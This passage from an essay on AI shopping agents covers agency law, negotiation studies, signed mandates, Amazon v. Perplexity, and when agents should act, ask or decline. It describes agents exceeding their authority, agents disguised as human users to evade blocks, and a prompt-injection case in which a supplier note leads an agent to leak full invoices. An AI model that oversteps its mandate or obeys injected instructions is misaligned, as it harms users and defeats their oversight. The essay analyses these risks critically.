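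The estimated cost of having the weaker agent comes from 39 negotiations that every pairing in the comparison completed. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when playing both sides. When a weaker model was the seller, it received 7% to 14% less. These models are now old, and GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents.

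The comparison matters for agent advocates because a model small enough to run on the traveller's laptop might have to bargain against a much stronger one in an airline's data centre. Zhu and colleagues raise the same worry about small models on consumers' devices. Still, 2% of a $3,000 holiday is $60, and the disloyal agent in Riedl and Desai's invented example cost its user almost 6%, so someone could reasonably prefer a loyal agent that bargained slightly worse.

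Some agents in the experiment exceeded their budgets, but others wasted money while staying within them. Buyer models generally bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when the budget allowed it, often after telling the seller their budget when asked, although their instructions were not to reveal it unless necessary. An agent that made this mistake with the traveller's $3,000 would treat the most it could spend as the amount it should spend. She would overpay even though the agent had authority for the purchase and no disloyal motive.

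Giving the agent a description of the user instead of a number creates a different problem. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) ran 720 simulated conversations between a headphone shop's agent and a buyer's agent. In half of them, the buyer's agent had a maximum budget of between $50 and $500 and strict orders to keep it secret. In the other half, it had no budget, only a profile of its user, such as a graduate student who had to watch every dollar or an audiophile with an expensive home system. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the user would pay.

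Agents revealed far more about how much a user would pay when they had the user's profile than when they had a secret budget. For each extra dollar a user was supposed to be willing to pay, the estimate rose by about $1.00 with a profile and by only $0.21 with a budget. Removing references to the user's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations lowered the first figure only to $0.93. The remaining clues were in how the agent shopped. An agent for the student questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while an agent for the audiophile asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $399.99.

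Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role in these conversations, and Alavi and Nozari decided what each imaginary user would pay. The estimates may therefore be based partly on stereotypes of students and audiophiles that the same model put into the conversations. The shop's agent didn't use the estimates to charge anyone more, so the study shows only how a seller might exploit a buyer.

The researchers call the underlying mechanism role coherence. An agent that faithfully plays a particular person will shop in ways that reveal what she can pay. They argue that telling the agent to be discreet won't solve this, because its whole manner of shopping reveals the information, not a single secret it could withhold. Their proposed remedies include an anonymizing intermediary, which would make the service somewhat less personalized. The result also supports Pitkin's point about Jones. Someone who has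 fallen in love with a house may do better to send a friend who will ask about the damp than one who will share her excitement.

### Whether people prefer what serves them best

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much control people want to keep while an AI helps them bargain. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, and players earned a bonus based on how much they gained. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help that they could use or ignore on any turn. An Advisor suggested a move that the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three.

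When asked which they would want in another game, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no AI.

But groups did best with access to the Delegate. Groups without AI, from an earlier experiment, had achieved about 54% of the maximum possible gain. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. The paper's abstract calls the Delegate's improvement significant, but it was no longer significant after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). The gain for individual players was smaller, at 2.8 points, and even less certain.

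Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate did better because people couldn't scale back its offers. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and nearly half of those changes made the trade smaller. With the Coach, players kept their original decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time. Each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took about 10 seconds to respond, so time pressure may explain some of this.

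Most people, then, didn't choose the arrangement with the best average result, but it isn't clear that they chose badly. Nobody had told them how well the AI played. In games where the Delegate was available, players who never let it make an offer earned slightly more on average than those who did, perhaps because stronger players preferred to make their own offers. Some people also valued control for its own sake. One participant who chose the Advisor liked still having "full control", a concern Enoch calls sovereignty.

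The game also made it unusually easy to tell what was good for someone. Each chip had a fixed value, so a player with more money had done better, while a real traveller may care about many things that have no set value. Much of the Delegate's apparent benefit also went to the group as a whole. A go-between can reasonably aim to improve the result for all three players, but a representative owes loyalty to one of them.

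Even if later experiments confirm that the Delegate gets better results, an Advisor still won't have permission to act like one. A player who picks the Advisor has allowed it only to suggest moves. If it began submitting them because she would earn more that way, it would be like a stockbroker who may only recommend shares but buys them with a client's money. The client might be delighted when the price rises, and could ratify the purchase. But if profit gave the broker authority, nobody could know whether he had it until the price moved, and a later fall might take it away. Expected profit can't give him authority either, since it is only another forecast.

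Better results give people a good reason to grant more authority. To encourage this, Zhu and colleagues suggest showing users how well the agent has performed and adding a veto window, in which the agent displays a proposed move and submits it unless the user objects in time. They warn that a user who felt obliged to check every move would lose much of the benefit. Because the design treats silence as approval, the user has to agree to it before the first window opens. A traveller can extend her agent's authority by agreeing to veto windows for hotel bookings, but the agent is trying to extend its own authority if it then opens one for a $2,600 trip to Lisbon without her agreement.

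## Who is bound when an agent oversteps, and who may refuse to deal with it?

An airline that receives a $2,600 booking for Lisbon sees a name, a valid card and a completed form. It can't tell whether the traveller agreed to veto windows, set a budget or asked to see every fare first. If businesses had to check a customer's private instructions to her agent before each sale, few would deal with agents. The law therefore sometimes lets a third party hold a principal to a deal she never authorized.

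### What the principal led others to believe

An agent's actual authority depends on what the principal communicated to the agent. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did.

In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, an English case from 1964, a property company never appointed a managing director, but its board let one director act as if he held the post. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay them because it had not appointed him. The Court of Appeal made the company pay because the board, by letting him run the business, had in effect told outsiders that he could do what managing directors usually do, including hiring architects.

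The appearance of authority has to come from the principal. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a manager at a shipping company falsely told the other side that his superiors had approved a three-year charter. The other side knew that he couldn't agree to such a deal on his own, and it had only his word that they had approved it. The House of Lords held that the company owed nothing, because an agent can't give himself authority by claiming to have it.

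A personal agent that told the airline "my model gives a 97% chance that she would agree" would be in the manager's position. The claim comes from the agent, so the airline couldn't trace its belief in the agent's authority to her. A prediction from the airline's own model wouldn't help either, because she has done nothing to suggest that anyone could buy the seat for her.

The airline could reply that her past purchases are also conduct, and that it has seen her buy nine nonrefundable tickets. If she bought them herself, they show only what she buys. But if her agent bought them and she paid and flew each time, she has given the airline good reason to think that the agent may buy a tenth. The two histories could support equally accurate forecasts, but only the second would support apparent authority.

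Apparent authority protects people who relied on an impression that the principal created and could have corrected. It can outlast actual authority. Suppose the traveller disconnects her agent on Monday, but a delayed task sends a booking on Tuesday to a hotel that has dealt with the agent for a year. Under section 3.11, the hotel can rely on the agent's apparent authority as long as it can reasonably believe the agent still acts for her, so she should also tell the hotel when she ends the agent's authority.

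Many current agents don't fit this rule well, because the third party doesn't know an agent is involved. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) reports Meta as saying that when Muse browses the internet, this "will appear as your activity". A shop that sees an ordinary customer session thinks the customer is clicking the buttons herself, so it has no belief about an agent's authority. A court would therefore have to ask whether the clicks count as hers.

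### Who pays for the unwanted fare

Suppose the traveller told her agent to show her any fare before paying, but it bought a $900 nonrefundable ticket without asking. Her employer then moved her leave again. The agent had no actual authority to buy the ticket, and she hasn't ratified the purchase.

She may be able to cancel without penalty if she notices quickly. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted price for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The rule covers bookings made directly with the airline at least a week before departure. If she finds the ticket in a summary three days later, she has to rely on more general law.

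Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The airline therefore has a contract with somebody, and the traveller can't escape it merely by showing that she never saw the fare.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat the act of someone's software as her own because they class the program as a tool. They also recognize that later programs might act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the definition. If a court applied the tool comparison strictly, her private instruction to the agent would not affect whether she was bound to the airline. If it treated the agent more like an assistant, it would ask whether she had led the airline to believe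 that the agent had authority to act for her. She probably did so by connecting the agent to her account and card.

Section 10 of the Act also lets an individual cancel the effect of an error she made while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The classic example is a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. The traveller's case is different because her own agent made the mistake, and the airline's website probably showed a page for reviewing the order, which the agent clicked through.

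If the airline keeps the money, she might dispute the charge with her bank. Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But it defines unauthorized use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. This definition clearly covers purchases by a thief who copied her card number, but probably not those by an agent she gave the card to, because the agent had apparent authority even though it broke her instruction.

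An Alabama court reached this result for a human agent in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). A man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held the cardholder responsible because he had voluntarily given the card to someone who then misused it. He was liable even though he had asked American Express to keep the total on his account below a set amount. A $3,000 budget that exists only in a conversation between the traveller and her agent would protect her even less.

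Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. Its definition of an unauthorized transfer requires only that the person who started the transfer lacked actual authority and that the consumer received no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave the means of access to her account, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, if she gives a relative or co-worker access and the helper exceeds the limits she set, she bears the whole loss until she notifies the bank.

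Both regulations also refer to use by a "person", which they define as a human being or an organization. A bank could argue that software is neither, so the traveller made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool. She could argue that the agent's provider is an organization and made the payment. Either way, she gave the agent access to her money, so the outcome for the $900 ticket is probably the same. The choice between these arguments could matter more if a bug made the agent pay a company she had never dealt with, because she could then say that the provider made a transfer she had no part in.

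These rules seem less harsh when one compares how well each party could have prevented the loss. The traveller chose the agent and could have limited its card, while the bank and the airline had no way to know about her instruction. But the provider could have prevented the purchase most easily, by making the agent stop before paying, and none of these rules makes it liable. To recover money from the provider, the traveller would need a claim under their contract or general liability law, and the contract may limit the amount.

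### The European comparison

France and Germany start from rules on mandates that resemble the law of agency. Under article 1156 of the French Civil Code, a principal is not bound by what a representative did without authority or beyond it, unless the third party legitimately believed the representative had authority, especially because of the principal's behaviour or statements. The airline could therefore make nearly the same argument in a French court as in an American one.

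German law separates an agent's power to bind the principal from what the principal has permitted the agent to do. An employer can give a buyer a broad power to make contracts and privately tell him to spend no more than €3,000. If he spends €4,000, the employer is usually bound and has a claim against the buyer. If the buyer had no power at all, the contract doesn't bind the employer unless she approves it, under section 177 of the Civil Code. If she doesn't, the seller can claim from the buyer personally under section 179, although a buyer who didn't know he lacked power owes less, and a seller who should have known gets nothing. Such a claim, like one under the common law's warranty of authority, is worth little against software.

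The larger difference is in payments. The EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. For most online payments, she must also confirm her identity with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the confirmation must be tied to a specific amount and payee. An agent can't normally complete that step without her. Some payments are exempt, including small ones and those to payees she has marked as trusted, and an agent could make these without asking her.

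If she denies authorizing a payment, the bank's record that her card or app was used isn't necessarily enough under article 72 to prove that she authorized it. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. But she bears the loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she broke her security duties deliberately or through gross negligence. A bank might argue that giving an agent her login details was grossly negligent, and European courts haven't yet settled when that argument should succeed.

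Article 76 uses something close to a prediction. It covers payments that a customer authorized without fixing the exact amount, such as a hotel's charge to her card for extras. She can claim a refund if the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her previous spending pattern, her contract with the bank and the circumstances. If her extras usually cost €40 and the hotel takes €900, her history helps to show what she had agreed to. The rule only provides for refunds, so a hotel can't use the same history to charge a guest who never gave it permission.

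None of this makes a nonrefundable fare refundable. EU law lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so the traveller could return a coat that her agent shouldn't have bought. But that right doesn't cover air tickets or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. If she had approved the airline and the €900 with her fingerprint, she would have authorized the payment even if the screen had shown nothing about refunds.

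### Signed evidence of a mandate

Disputes like these would be easier to resolve if the airline could check the agent's mandate before selling the ticket. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the systems that already let people log in to one website through another. One credential would identify the user and another the agent. A third, the delegation token, would link the two and record what the user permits. A shop could then verify that the agent was acting for a real person and that she had limited it to, for example, travel purchases, and it would know whom to contact if something went wrong.

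Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records particular purchases in signed digital documents called mandates, a narrower sense of the word than the grant of authority itself. When the user is present, she signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. When she expects to be away, she signs an intent mandate that describes what she wants and sets conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The agent can then buy when it finds an offer that fits. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

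The two kinds of approval leave different evidence. If the traveller signs a cart containing one flight at $900, she can hardly deny having approved that flight at that price. If she signs an intent to spend up to $3,000 on a holiday, the signature proves that the words are hers and unaltered, but not that she meant them to cover a nonrefundable fare. The airline would still have to interpret them, as an assistant would.

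More detailed forms help, but somebody has to decide what a blank means. The code Google first published for the protocol has an optional field for whether the items must be refundable, and by default they need not be. A traveller who never thought about refunds could therefore sign a mandate that looks as if she didn't want them. That could leave her worse off than having no record, because she has communicated the signed mandate to the airline and it can support apparent authority. A default that an engineer chose could then help bind her.

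The same record would protect her if it included the right limit. An airline that received a mandate marked "show me every fare before paying" couldn't reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to pay before showing her the fare. The limit would then bind the airline as well as the agent, unlike a private instruction, which binds only the agent. Users have good reason to put the limits they care about in the part of the mandate that sellers can read, although a seller who sees the $3,000 limit may try to charge the full amount.

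The Legal Context Protocol records what agents agree to. Such a record could show that the agent received the no-refund clause and when it accepted the clause. This would help the traveller find out what happened and help the airline prove its terms. But like Anne's signature on the magazine's check, the record wouldn't prove that the agent was allowed to accept them.

In Europe, the new digital identity wallets could carry evidence that someone may act for another person or a company. This evidence would take the form of an electronic attestation, a signed statement that someone has a certain characteristic or right, such as a degree or a driving licence. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, which requires member states to offer wallets by the end of 2026, lists powers and mandates to represent people and companies among the facts that official sources must be able to confirm. A daughter could use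 an attestation to show a pharmacy that she may collect her father's medicine, and a qualified attestation has the same legal effect as a paper one. The system is designed for representatives with a legal identity, which a personal agent lacks. An attestation might therefore name the agent's provider, or the user might present her own identity and attach a separate credential for the agent.

All of these systems can expose a forged approval or an agent that has already been switched off, and they can enforce any limit that software can check, such as a cap on the total price. They help less with the choices that users leave open, which an agent makes by consulting its model of the user. If an agent predicted that the user doesn't need refunds and wrote that into a mandate, and she signed it without reading, the agent's prediction would appear in the record as her instruction.

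### Amazon v. Perplexity

A third party may know exactly what a user has authorized and still refuse to deal with her agent. Amazon refused to deal with the optional agent in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. The agent, called the Assistant, can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and place orders. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop, then sued it in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get around technical barriers. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising.

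On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, "notwithstanding any permission granted by the user", in the words of Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). On this reasoning, the Assistant needed Amazon's permission to enter its computers as well as the customer's permission to enter her account.

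The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that kept using people's Facebook accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court in that case imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and goes to the bank carrying a shotgun. The friend's permission to open the box doesn't oblige the bank to let the borrower in.

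Perplexity asked the judge to suspend the injunction during an appeal and to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. She refused both requests, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction briefly, then for the length of the appeal. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported the suspension on 17 March, so the ban had hardly any time to take effect.

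After hearing argument in June, three judges vacated the injunction on 4 August. They concluded that the user, not the Assistant, had accessed Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and that the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. They treated the Assistant as a tool, so it could not be what the law calls "whoever". They did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's prohibition.

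The judges held that Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's computers either. Its Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Amazon argued that the instructions made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, but the judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions didn't amount to entry. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

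The decision depends heavily on these details. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that a provider might still be liable if it controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly. A court could therefore rule differently on an agent that runs in a provider's data centre with its own browser, even if it bought the same socks for the same customer. The judges also limited their ruling to the hacking laws and left open claims based on contract or other legal wrongs.

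The court also weighed the harm on each side. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price for a customer. The judges found this argument weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns didn't convince them. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

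On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026), and on 10 September the court left the decision in place. The dispute then returned to Judge Chesney's court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026).

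Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that by 1 December the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue. No court has yet decided the case as a whole. The March ruling that a user's permission wasn't enough no longer supports an injunction, but the appeals court answered a different question instead.

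That answer can hurt users, because if the traveller is the one accessing Amazon, she is also the one who breaks its rules when her agent does. The appeals court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. Amazon seems unlikely to sue many of its own shoppers, but it could close their accounts. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

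### Is there a right to send an agent?

Perplexity says it is fighting for "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The general argument is that people may have an agent do anything they are allowed to do themselves, as long as the agent can prove whom it acts for. The traveller may log in to a shop, compare prices and buy a suitcase. If her agent does only those things, in her account and within her limits, the shop seems to lose nothing it had a right to. Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* defends a version of this argument.

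The argument is strongest when the user can't easily act in person. A blind customer may already use software that reads the screen aloud, and someone with a hand injury may ask a neighbour to click for her. A shop that banned both would need a very good reason. It is hard to draw a clear line between these helpers and an agent that also chooses the product.

Many permissions are personal. A gym member can't send a friend to use the pool, and a student can't send one to sit an exam. Even when a task doesn't depend on who performs it, a mandate gives an agent no more power than the principal has. A traveller can authorize her agent to make an offer to a shop, but the shop can normally turn it down.

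The English case *Said v Butt* (1920) shows how far that freedom can reach. A theatre refused to sell a critic a ticket for a first night because of a quarrel, so he had a friend buy one without saying whom it was for. The theatre turned him away at the door, and the court held that it had never made a contract with him. Amazon, by contrast, is willing to sell to the customer and objects only to her agent. That makes its refusal harder to justify, because it gets the same customer and the same payment whether she or her agent places the order.

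When Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, shoppers saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also complained that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. If that is right, Amazon's security objection is weaker, but a shop can't easily check. An agent that stored thousands of logins insecurely would put the shop's customers at risk, and the shop would probably have to deal with the fraud.

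Amazon also says that delivery apps and online travel agencies respect restaurants' and airlines' decisions about whether to take part, and that agents should do the same. The comparison fits an agent that presents itself as a marketplace and lists Amazon's goods. It fits less well when a customer sends an agent to use their existing Amazon account, because that agent is more like a friend collecting a meal for a diner than a delivery company.

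Amazon also has a good commercial reason to refuse agents. It expects to recover part of its investment in its store from advertising, a business worth $68.6 billion according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* (2026). Amazon says that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages, and Perplexity replied that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the adverts. If agents ignored all the adverts, a shop that used them to help fund its warehouse, reviews and search engine might raise prices for everyone, including customers who shopped for themselves. But a shop has no general right to a customer's attention, and someone who sends her brother to the supermarket doesn't see the displays either. The threat to Amazon's advertising income therefore doesn't show that agents wrong anyone.

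Europe's Payment Services Directive offers a compromise. If a customer consents, her bank must let a licensed company see her account or start payments from it, even if the company has no contract with the bank. The company has to identify itself each time. The bank can refuse access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorized or fraudulent use, so losing business to a competitor isn't enough. Legislators created this right for bank accounts, where customers have few alternatives and regulators supervise everyone involved. They could create a similar right for large shopping platforms, but a small shop with its own website would have a better case for an exemption.

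Without such a right, an agent that proves its identity is easier to exclude. Websites publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. Amazon's file lists 99 agents that may not fetch any page, according to Search Engine Journal. Amazon couldn't list Muse, because Meta had published no label for it. A provider that wants its agent to keep shopping therefore has a reason to let it pass as the customer, but then the shop can't see what the customer authorized.

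## When should an agent act, ask or decline?

An agent considering a purchase from a shop can place the order, ask its user first, or decline. The difference between prediction and authority suggests a way to choose in two steps.

The agent first works out whether its mandate covers the action, reading its user's instructions as a reasonable human agent would. If the mandate doesn't cover the action, or if this is unclear and the stakes are significant, the agent must get the user's permission, even if it is sure she would say yes. If she says no, or the agent can't reach her in time, it should decline to act.

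If the action is within the mandate, the agent already has authority, so a prediction can settle whether a question is worth the interruption. The agent should act without asking when

(1 − p) × L < c

Here p is the probability that the agent's guess is right, L is the loss if the guess is wrong, and c is the burden of interrupting the user. The left side is the average loss from acting on the guess. The right side is the time and attention the user spends on a question that would prevent that loss.

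The formula is a simple case of an older idea, the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work published in 1956 and 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve the result and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time. The paper criticizes agents that ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed level, because no single level suits every task. Under the formula, the agent should act without asking only if p is greater than 1 − c/L. If an interruption costs $5, the agent must be more than 50% sure when a mistake would cost $10, but more than 98.75% sure when a mistake would cost $400.

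The mandate check is necessary even if a lack of authority is counted as a large loss. The formula counts L only when the guess is wrong, but an unauthorized purchase wrongs the traveller even if she would have bought the same thing. When the agent asks about something outside its mandate, her answer can also give it permission to act, which it can't get just by knowing more about her.

### Three choices on one holiday

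Suppose the traveller has asked for a holiday under $3,000, and her instruction allows the agent to buy nonrefundable fares. The figures below are invented to illustrate the procedure.

| Choice | Within the mandate? | p | L | c | Average loss from guessing | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A window or an aisle seat | Yes | 0.80 | $10 | $5 | $2 | Choose the seat |
| A nonrefundable fare | Yes | 0.95 | $400 | $5 | $20 | Ask first |
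| An airline credit card | No | 0.99 | | | The formula doesn't apply | Get permission or decline |

The agent is more confident about the fare than the seat, but it should ask only about the fare, because a mistake there would cost the user 40 times as much.

The airline offers the credit card at checkout, with bonus miles that she would almost certainly want. If an unwanted card would cost her $300 in fees and trouble, the formula gives an average loss of $3, which is less than the $5 cost of interrupting her. An agent that skipped the mandate check would therefore apply for credit in her name, even though she asked only for a holiday.

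Even within the mandate, the formula depends on accurate estimates. If the agent puts its accuracy on the fare at 0.99 when it is really 0.95, it calculates an average loss of $4 and buys the ticket without asking. The best shopping model in Deng and colleagues' experiment matched only about 63% of people's choices, so a claim of 99% accuracy would need strong evidence.

An agent can sometimes improve its guess without interrupting anyone, for example by checking which seats the traveller chose before. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep searching for an answer or ask a busy person. The larger the penalty for asking, the more failed searches the agent should make before it asks. In the paper's example, it asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. Even when searching makes the agent surer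 about the seat, it doesn't give the agent permission to use the credit card.

### Losses that can't be undone

L depends heavily on whether the user can correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the value of asking with the value of acting and letting the user correct the result. Suppose the $400 fare comes with free cancellation for 24 hours, and the traveller will read the confirmation that evening. L might then be only $10 of trouble, for an average loss of 50 cents, so the agent should book. If she is on a three-day hike without a phone signal, L is $400 again.

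Some losses have no obvious price. An agent can't take back a passport number it sent to the wrong hotel, or a blunt message that an old friend has already read. It could assign a dollar value to either mistake, but that value would be another guess about what matters to its user.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) suggest placing checkpoints by kind of action, with human attention concentrated on changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, moments of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the user. The checkpoint has to come before the payment or the message. Placing checkpoints this way seems a better default than the formula when nobody can estimate L. A user could still waive a checkpoint, for example by telling her agent that it may always send her passport number to hotels she has approved.

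Public documents rarely explain where an agent's checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other sources about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the rules for using tools, 6 the placement of checkpoints, and 2 ways to recover from a mistake. Providers may have controls they don't describe, so these figures measure only what the documents disclose.

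### When to decline

The formula counts only the user's own losses. Suppose the traveller shares a booking with her brother, and moving both of them to a later flight would save her $80 but make him miss his first day in a new job. She can authorize the agent to change her flight, but not his. The agent should decline to move him unless he agrees, even if she tells it to go ahead. Otherwise he might learn of the change at the airport. Shi and DiFranzo point out that even when a company has a complete technical record of an action, the person affected may have had no notice of it and have no way to correct it.

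An agent also has to understand what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. This is often helpful, as when an agent finishes a task without reading a private file, but it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the aim and not just the method. If the traveller turns down a flight because it is too expensive, the agent may look for a cheaper one, but it should stop looking if she has decided not to go.

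### Small acts that add up

A long trip might involve 30 choices as small as the seat. Guessing every time would cost the traveller $60 on average, while 30 separate questions would cost her $150, so guessing is better under the formula. But the agent could put its 30 guesses in one list for her to correct, which would be better than either alternative even if reading the list cost her $20.

Actions that are each permitted can also exceed the mandate when combined. The agent may be allowed to buy any one of three room upgrades, but buying all three would break the $3,000 limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to notice. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into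 a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would disclose the full invoices, which she had ruled out.

The researchers tested how well people catch such requests by asking 80 volunteers to each decide whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. People who saw a summary of the combined consequence, alongside the original instruction and the supporting evidence, approved 24.2%.

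Most of the improvement seems to have come from having more facts. Another group saw the same facts as a plain chronological log and approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. The adjusted difference between the log and the summary was about eight percentage points, but the study was too small to rule out no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people with the summary did no better than people with the log. People also took a median of 33 seconds to deal with the summary, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt. Agents may have reason to ask fewer questions if better ones can take longer to answer.

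An agent should apply the mandate check to the result of the whole sequence of actions as well as to the next action. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring system does something like this by tracking which data went into each file. When evidence is missing, it reports the case as "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. The version they tested blocked unknown cases along with known violations, but a personal agent could ask its user about the unknown cases instead.

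### Prompts that nobody reads

The formula assumes that asking prevents the mistake, which is true only if the user considers the question. People who face too many prompts often stop reading them, a problem known as consent fatigue or approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of its requests to carry out particular actions, but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. The rejection rate suggests that they pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge.

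The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

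Reviewers of AI-written code show a similar pattern. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers approved more of the code over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. The paper interprets this as a sign that they were inspecting the code less, although they may also have had good reason to trust it more.

The formula gives an agent less reason to ask when the user has stopped reading its questions. Suppose the traveller would catch only 14% of the agent's mistakes about fares. Asking about the nonrefundable fare would then save her 14% of $20, or $2.80, which is less than the $5 cost of interrupting her. Her inattention should not count as a reason to skip the question, because a provider could then free its agent from asking by writing prompts that everyone ignored. The better response is to ask fewer, clearer questions.

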